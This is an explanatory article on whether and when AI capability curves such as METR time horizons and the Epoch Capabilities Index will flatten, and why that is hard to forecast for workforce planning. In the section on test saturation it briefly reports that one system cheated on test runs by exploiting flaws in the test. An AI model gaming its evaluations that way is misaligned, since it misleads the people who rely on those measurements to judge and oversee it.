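# When AI progress will slow, and why this is hard to forecast for labour-market planning

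## What does it mean for an AI capability curve to flatten?

A capability curve plots a measure of what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do against their release dates. Such curves have risen steeply for years. A curve flattens when its growth rate falls and stays lower. A plateau is the extreme case, in which growth stops. Nobody knows when flattening will come or how capable AI systems will be when it does, which makes it hard to decide now which skills people will need in several years.

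A college may have to decide in 2026 whether to add a hundred places to its four-year software engineering degree. Students who enrol that year graduate in 2030, so the value of the extra places depends on what AI systems can do by then and what employers still pay people to do. If AI progress slows in 2027, AI systems may still need a trained person working with them on most projects, and a college that didn't add places will have turned away students employers wanted. If progress continues at its recent pace, the larger class may graduate into a field that hires few beginners.

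Other planners face the same problem over different periods. An employer that takes on trainees may wait a year or two before their work covers their wages. A government that rewrites a school curriculum may wait a decade before the first pupils taught under it look for work. This delay between a decision and its effect on the workforce is called the lead time, and the longer it is, the more the decision depends on a guess about AI.

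### How researchers measure capability

The simplest measure of capability is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and the usable range is often narrower. Errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect system below 100%, and guessing alone earns about 25% on questions with four options, as Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Outside the usable range, a benchmark cannot measure progress. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was much better than its predecessor, GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Ho and colleagues, most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months of their introduction.

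METR, a research non-profit, devised a measure called the time horizon, which has no maximum score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the procedure.

The researchers first timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of a set of 170 tasks. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length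 of two hours. Where no usable human times existed, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, each AI system tried every task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked each run as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a curve that relates the system's probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. With t for the length of the task and h for the time horizon, the curve is

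p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is how the 50% point can be read straight off the fit. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 1, with natural logarithms. The system then succeeds on 50% of attempts at two-hour tasks, 80% at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Real systems behave roughly like this: Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

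A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually works several times faster than a person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

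The formula sets no upper limit on h, but in practice a shortage of long tasks limits how high it can be measured. In METR's enlarged task set, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set. Even with better data, horizons of months would be hard to interpret, because the tasks are self-contained while most human projects of that length involve working with others (METR, 2026).

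Errors in the human times are a limited problem for judging whether the curve is flattening. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked METR's figures and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes the horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks.

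The last common measure goes back to benchmarks and joins them together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 of them into a single scale by a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI system gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

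score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Systems that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark supply the link between the two. The slope matters because some benchmarks spread their difficulty more widely than others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on this scale, yet Epoch AI calculates that a system must gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML.

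ECI values have meaning only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and there is no maximum. A system at 150 is therefore not 15% better than one at 130. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point difference should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that a single number can sum up a system's abilities. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, concede that it cannot do so cleanly, and they chose it because it was the simplest thing to try.

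### Exponential and logistic growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. For a time horizon that starts at H₀ and has a doubling time d, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Kwa and colleagues estimate d, the doubling time, at 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. Over a four-year degree course, that rate multiplies the horizon by about 130. Halving the doubling time squares that factor, to nearly 18,000. A seemingly modest error in a college's estimate of the growth rate will therefore produce a very large error in its forecast for 2030.

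A logistic curve, or sigmoid, is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential, then slows and approaches a ceiling K:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the initial proportional growth rate, when the horizon is far below its ceiling, and m is the date of the inflection point, where the horizon reaches half its ceiling and growth per unit of time starts to fall. The proportional growth rate is r × (1 − H/K). When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, this rate has fallen by a tenth, which would be hard to notice. By the inflection point it has fallen by half. The curve therefore flattens in the proportional sense well before the inflection point, while each year still adds more hours to the horizon than the year before.

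### Why a bend depends on the vertical axis

Suppose a time horizon rises from 2 hours to 4 and then to 6 in successive years. On an ordinary scale, where each hour takes up the same height, this is a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the line flattens, because the step from 2 to 4 is a full doubling and the step from 4 to 6 is only about 0.6 of one.

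The table extends this example and compares it with a horizon that doubles every year. The last measure is the success rate on a benchmark of only four-hour tasks, calculated from the time-horizon formula with β = 1. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon gains 2 hours a year** | 2 h | 4 h | 6 h | 8 h | 10 h |
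| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 33% | 50% | 60% | 67% | 71% |
| **Horizon doubles every year** | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
| Doublings since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |

In the lower half of the table, the same system's time horizon rises steeply, its count of doublings rises in a straight line, and its benchmark score begins to level off. The ECI behaves much like the count of doublings. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, and Ho and colleagues found that a linear relation between their capability score and the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85% of the variation between systems. Steady progress on the ECI and exponential growth of the time horizon are therefore largely the same trend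 shown on different scales.

Researchers looking for a change of pace usually plot the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, as in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line and any bend is easy to see. Under this convention, the growth rate is measured in doublings per year for a time horizon and in points per year for the ECI.

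The convention is sensible, but equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not always equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task is for an AI, separately from how long it takes a person. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system's horizon could grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and more slowly after that, even if the underlying ability improved at a steady pace.

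A planner may also have good reason to care about the horizon in hours. In the upper half of the table, the growth rate falls from the second year on, which counts as flattening if it lasts. But the horizon still grows from a quarter of a working day to more than a whole one, and that could matter more to the college.

### What people mean by a plateau

People use the word "plateau" for at least three different things, and each would give the college a different reason to act.

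One is test saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell stronger systems apart, whether or not they are still improving. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, uses "plateau" in this sense, to mean that the leading systems get nearly identical scores and the benchmark no longer helps anyone choose between them. The lower half of the table shows how this happens, with the yearly gain on four-hour tasks shrinking from 17 points to 9 while the horizon keeps doubling. A harder test solves the problem. Combined measures also need a supply of harder tests. Epoch AI, for example, gives a system an ECI value only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Saturation can occur during rapid progress, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports both fast improvement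 and growing difficulty in measuring it.

True flattening is a change in the AI systems themselves, and it does not require progress to stop. If the doubling time of the horizon lengthened from six months to twelve and stayed there, the horizon would grow 16-fold over a four-year course instead of 256-fold. AI would still be improving quickly by the standards of most technologies, but the college would be preparing its students for a very different 2030.

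Third, AI's effects on work could level off, including its effects on hiring, wages and the tasks that employers hand over to machines. No capability curve measures these effects. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that company heads have changed strategy because of the time-horizon chart, though the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and its task times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have results that can't be scored automatically. Effects on work could therefore level off while capability is still rising, if the remaining obstacles lie in the parts of a job that the tests leave out. They could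 also keep growing for years after capability stopped improving, as employers learned to use the systems they already had.

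## Are the curves flattening now?

By early December 2026, none of the main capability curves had flattened. In software and mathematics, AI systems have improved faster since 2024 than before. The evidence is weaker than the smooth charts suggest, though, because many of the tests are now too easy for the newest systems. If progress slowed a few months ago, the measurements might not show it yet. Researchers know even less about work that a computer can't mark, because they have only begun to collect results.

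### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons go back to systems released in 2019. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best systems had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and compared the doubling times under the old and new tasks, using three starting dates:

| AI systems included | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
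|---|---|---|
| Released from 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released from 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released from 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means that the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year. At 89 days it grows about 17-fold.

Growth has been faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but how much faster depends on the set. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also rerun only 14 systems on the new tasks, compared with 33 on the old set.

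METR's next results approached the limit of what its method could measure. In February 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the task set was nearly saturated. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

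METR then had to judge new systems by other means. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The system solved some that every public system METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend. This conclusion is much less precise than a measured horizon, and the results might also have been consistent with a moderate slowdown.

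On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

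A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for systems released from 2024 on. This difference isn't good evidence of flattening, because the change of tasks in January moved the same figure by about as much, from 109 days to 89. Faisal also reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which is a further weakness. The update is good evidence that the horizon is still growing exponentially, but it can't show whether growth is somewhat faster or slower than a year ago.

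### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A few strong releases at the end of a chart can make steady growth look like acceleration. To avoid this mistake, Epoch AI's April 2026 study judged curves by how well they predicted later results. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a version of the unusual machine-learning problems that also feed into the ECI.

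Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which means constant growth. Another allowed the line at most one bend, and a third used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other systems. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. The other five candidates curve upwards: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola is the most extreme because it reaches infinity at a finite date.

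The test, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates real forecasting. Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the earliest results, at least four or five of them, and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more result, refitted the curves and repeated the process up to the present. For the time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI also checked whether the choice of best curve depended on any single release, by leaving out results one at a time and ranking the curves again.

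The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other systems and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This matters for forecasts because the pair of lines would mean that growth sped up once and has been steady since, while any of the upward curves would mean that it is still speeding up.

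The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark tests something developers have not concentrated on, because a system gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real change of pace.

Epoch AI designed the study to test for acceleration, so it had limited ability to detect a slowdown. Five of its eight curves could bend only upwards, and only the line with one bend and the pair of lines could have shown slower growth. The pair of lines, which compared reasoning models with their predecessors, showed reasoning models improving faster on three measures. The data end in April 2026, so they don't cover any later slowdown.

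Later ECI scores help fill the gap. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 points, five more than the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a line starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by November 2026. The new record is about six points above that line, or more than five months ahead of it. Two systems are too few to establish a faster trend, and GPT-5 may not have been exactly on the old one, but both scores would have fallen below the line if progress had flattened.

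The two organisations' trends also agree reasonably well. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling time of a little over four months, close to METR's 131 days for systems released from 2023 on. For Anthropic's systems alone, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

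### How test saturation could hide a slowdown

The time horizon has no maximum, but test saturation still affects it. An attempt at a task gives the most information about a system's horizon when the system has an even chance of success. In the formula for the time horizon, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. For a system with a 12-hour horizon and β = 1, p is 50% on a 12-hour task, so p(1 − p) is 0.25. On a four-minute task, p is 99.4% and p(1 − p) is 0.0055. METR would need about 45 attempts at four-minute tasks to learn as much as from one attempt at a 12-hour task.

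The enlarged set has few long tasks, and none takes longer than 30 hours. For most of the long tasks, the human completion times are estimates. As systems improve, the result depends on fewer and fewer tasks.

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry compared researchers' estimates of task length with how long people later took, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Overestimated tasks are more likely to be classed among the longest, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated. Barry's rough correction would lower the time horizons of the best systems by about 30%, though he could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

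The horizon estimates also depend on the formula used to fit the curve. METR's curve assumes that a very capable system almost never fails a very easy task, but real systems occasionally do. A few such failures make the fitted curve less steep, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 35%.

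A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, and when Barry left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other systems' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just reflects noise in the results. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the system had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test.

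Errors of this size hardly matter over several years. A 35% cut is about 0.6 of a doubling, or eight weeks of progress at the rate METR measured from 2024 on. This helps explain why ErnestScribbler found doubling times so stable, even though accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

Over a few months, the same errors can hide a large change. Suppose the doubling time had risen from 90 days to 180 at the start of June 2026. By December the horizon would have doubled once instead of twice, leaving it at half the length the old trend predicted. Barry notes that METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so the shortfall would be no larger than the ordinary uncertainty in a single measurement. The interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider, spanning 3.6 doublings, or nearly eleven months of progress at the recent rate.

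Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than these intervals imply. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly redrawing tasks from its set, so much of their width comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. Much of this uncertainty is common to systems tested on the same tasks. For example, an unusually easy group of long tasks would raise both systems' results when comparing two systems. But the effect isn't always equal. The public tasks helped Opus 4.6 much more than other systems.

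### The nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Even precise horizon estimates can give a misleading growth rate, because some doublings are easier to achieve than others. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis, they found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes.

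They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, relating each task's difficulty to the time it takes humans. They also accounted for how a system's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent, as the standard method assumes.

To check that their model was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. They repeated this until they had predicted the results in every group. The new model's average error was smaller on all twelve of their measures of accuracy.

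Outside the flat stretch, the fitted curve is close to a straight line. The stretch mainly affects six systems that METR had given horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Because of the flat stretch, a rise from 4 minutes to 15, which counts as almost two doublings, may represent only a small improvement in ability.

This weakens one argument for acceleration. METR estimates 3.6 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the best systems crossed most of the flat stretch between those dates. A doubling time calculated from 2023 or 2024 onward includes some of these easy doublings, and part of the apparent speed-up may come from them.

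Growth since then needs another explanation. The best time horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve hours with Opus 4.6 in just under a year. It doubled about every three months, and all of that growth was above the flat stretch. With Barry's lower figure of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about four months, still well below the original seven months.

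Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend either. Their model also gives each system an ability score, which can be plotted without converting it to human time. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's published horizons may therefore work better as a general score for software ability than as literal task lengths, and that score has kept rising.

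Their main warning is that nobody knows how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human beyond about 30 hours, where the old task set ends. There could be another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. On a flat stretch, small improvements in AI would make the horizon rise sharply. On a steep one, the horizon would barely grow and the chart would bend, even if AI systems kept improving at the same pace. METR's November update extends into this range.

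### Growth by kind of task

Growth is clearly fast on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. These include most of METR's software tasks and the mathematics problems in Epoch AI's index. Developers can train systems on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, and that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in those areas. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

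Trends are less clear outside software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Two kinds of work could therefore improve at the same rate while one remained years behind the other. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, even though it tests programming with checkable results. Checkable results may not be enough for progress to accelerate if developers haven't trained systems for the particular conditions.

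Work inside AI companies is another unclear case. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons are 33 times shorter on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times shorter on Google's than estimates derived from METR's chart and the ECI.

For some kinds of task, how long people take isn't a useful scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR tried to measure time horizons for understanding videos and found only a weak link between how long a task took people and whether an AI could do it. A horizon calculated from such tasks would mean little, however many METR collected.

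Work that depends on judgment is the hardest to measure. When someone chooses a research direction, for example, it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may disagree even then. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of this kind from METR's November update. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, the systems rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had seen a related weakness in Mythos 5 in June, when the system made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

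These results show low performance, which doesn't imply a lack of progress. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on the design task "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every system had been "clearly below the bar". Someone who counted only usable designs would have found none either time and might have concluded that progress had stopped.

METR has also begun to use judgment tasks in its routine work. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September, one of its five tests used conceptual arguments that people had already rated. The existing ratings make scoring easier, but the result can be no better than those ratings. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread through the economy like earlier technologies, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said much more work was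 needed.

So far there are too few judgment tasks, and too few results on them, to calculate a doubling time. A college estimating how soon AI will write most routine code can at least start from a measured trend, but it has little more than two ratings, made a year apart, for estimating when AI will be able to decide which software is worth building.

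## Why can't the bend be predicted from the curve itself?

A logistic curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential one. Measurements from that stretch can't show how high the ceiling is, and the date of the inflection point depends on the ceiling. In February 2026 three researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the inflection point had already passed. New AI systems soon exceeded that curve's ceiling. The curve's shape is no better evidence that growth will stay exponential. Forecasters need other information, such as how often researchers invent new methods or how long unexplained trends usually last.

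### Two ceilings that fit the same data

Suppose that the best AI system has a time horizon of 5 hours, and that the horizon doubles every 4 months while it is far below its ceiling. The ceiling could be 100 hours or 10,000. Rearranging the logistic formula, with H for the horizon, K for the ceiling and m for the date of the inflection point, gives

H / (K − H) = e^(r(t − m))

The left side is the ratio of the horizon already reached to the distance left to the ceiling. The right side grows exponentially, so this ratio keeps doubling every 4 months even after the horizon's growth has slowed. At the inflection point, the horizon is half the ceiling and the ratio is 1.

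With a ceiling of 100 hours, today's ratio is 5/95, or 1/19. It must double about 4.25 times to reach 1, so the inflection point comes after 17 months. With a ceiling of 10,000 hours, the ratio is 5/9,995, or 1/1,999. It must double about 11 times, which takes 44 months.

| | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 39 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Today | 5 hours | 5 hours |
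| In 6 months | 13 hours | 14 hours |
| In 12 months | 30 hours | 40 hours |
| In 17 months | 50 hours | 94 hours |
| In 24 months | 77 hours | 310 hours |
| In 48 months | just under 100 hours | about 6,700 hours |

The proportional growth rate is r × (1 − H/K), so today it is 95% of r under the lower ceiling and 99.95% under the higher one. This difference of about 5% changes a four-month doubling time by six days. Nobody can measure the doubling time that precisely. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, that alone shortened one estimate by 18%.

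Waiting for more data reveals only slowly which ceiling applies. After 17 months, growth under the lower ceiling has fallen to half its original rate, but the two projected horizons still differ by less than a factor of two, which is within the usual uncertainty of a single METR measurement. Results from several systems would reveal the difference sooner, but students admitted to college today would already be well into their four-year course. By the time they finished, the horizon would be either 100 or 6,700 hours.

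Fitting the curve by computer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that three systems, released at equal intervals, have horizons of 1 hour, 2 hours and x hours. If x is between 2 and 4, exactly one logistic curve passes through all three points, and its ceiling is

K = 4 / (4 − x)

A third result of 3.5 hours gives a ceiling of 8 hours, while a result of 3.9 hours gives a ceiling of 40 hours, so an 11% increase in one measurement multiplies the ceiling by five. If the third result is exactly 4 hours, the growth is exponential and there is no ceiling.

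METR rejects logistic fits partly because small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. The argument is sound, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from METR's exponential fit, because the same data can't rule out a low ceiling. METR's other reason, that it has seen no evidence of slowing, is weaker because in the example almost no slowing would be visible today even if the ceiling were only 100 hours.

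The bend is much easier to predict when the ceiling is known, as it is for a benchmark scored out of 100%. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises exponential curves that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, drew through the scores on four benchmarks. Mollick's curve for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, stood at 87% on 5 March 2026 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. An S-shaped curve is a better choice for such scores. But the post also treats the S-shape as evidence against exponential improvement in the AI systems. That doesn't follow, because scores on a fixed test level off even when the time horizon keeps doubling.

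### An attempt to date the inflection point

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to find the inflection point in METR's data. They used the 15 systems that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single logistic curve by minimising the squared errors in the time horizon. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date, and they concluded that a plateau in the near future was at least plausible.

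The inflection date implies a ceiling, because the horizon at that point is half the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and xAI released Grok 4 in July, so the fitted curve must have been near those values at the inflection in early June. Doubling them gives a ceiling of roughly 3 to 3.7 hours.

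Growth slowed for a while in 2025. The horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released seven months later, which is less than one doubling. Someone with only these results could reasonably have suspected that the curve was bending.

The next results were much higher. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 systems. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, above the implied ceiling. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this result alone was not enough to refute the curve. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

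METR had by then switched to its enlarged task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. For a fair comparison, the curve's ceiling should rise by a similar proportion, to between about 4.7 and 5.7 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that. Even Barry's figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, which leaves out the public tasks, is above the adjusted ceiling. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May, 16 hours or more, confirmed that the ceiling was too low.

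### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, which separates two sources of progress. Base ability comes mainly from the amount of training data and the size of the system. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training behind reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model combines them as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

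Base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve, scaled by γ₁ and γ₂. For systems without reasoning, the reasoning term is zero. Suppose γ₁ × base is 20 minutes and γ₂ × reasoning is 5. The horizon is then 20 × (1 + 5) minutes, or 2 hours. If the reasoning term rises from 5 to 11, the horizon doubles to 4 hours without any improvement in base ability. Ge and colleagues chose multiplication because reasoning needs a strong base system and greatly increases what that system can do.

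The fitted inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, about two months after the release of o1-preview. For reasoning it was 6 June 2026, which was then four months away. On this account, gains in base ability were slowing just as reasoning took over, so the total appeared to follow a single exponential. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levelled off afterwards. Strong results in the spring of 2026 therefore count against the simple curve much more than against this model.

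Later results are a better test. In June 2026, at its inflection point, reasoning is at half its ceiling and base ability is already past half of its own. Neither can more than double after that, so the horizon can grow at most fourfold. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at METR's original seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of 5 or 6 hours in early July, so the model's ceiling is at most about 24 hours. As Faisal reported, the best systems can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again, but this ceiling also appears to have been too low.

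### Why the logistic curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared how closely five curves fit the 15 horizons. The table gives each curve's mean squared error, with the square root added to show the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
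| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve has by far the smallest error, but the researchers measured each curve's error on the same results they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable numbers can usually fit those results more closely without predicting new ones any better. The single logistic curve has three adjustable numbers and METR's exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and blame the small amount of data.

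A larger problem is that the newest systems account for almost all of the squared error when it is measured in minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a 10% error is 0.4 minutes, or 0.16 when squared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 10% error is 16 minutes, or about 260 when squared, which is some 1,600 times as large.

A curve can therefore score well in the table while badly misrepresenting earlier progress. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.5 hours and an inflection point in June 2025 that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result puts GPT-4's horizon at about half a minute. That is roughly an eighth of the measured value, but the error is only three and a half minutes, so it hardly affects the fit. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Judging the exponential by squared errors in minutes puts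 it at a disadvantage, and Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

The researchers' results depend heavily on the fitting method. The version with exponential base and reasoning includes an ordinary exponential as a special case, when the reasoning term is close to zero, so it should match the horizons at least as well as METR's curve. Yet its error is over eight times larger, because the researchers fitted it to the systems' successes and failures on individual tasks and then judged it on horizons. The table is therefore poor evidence about which shape of growth is correct.

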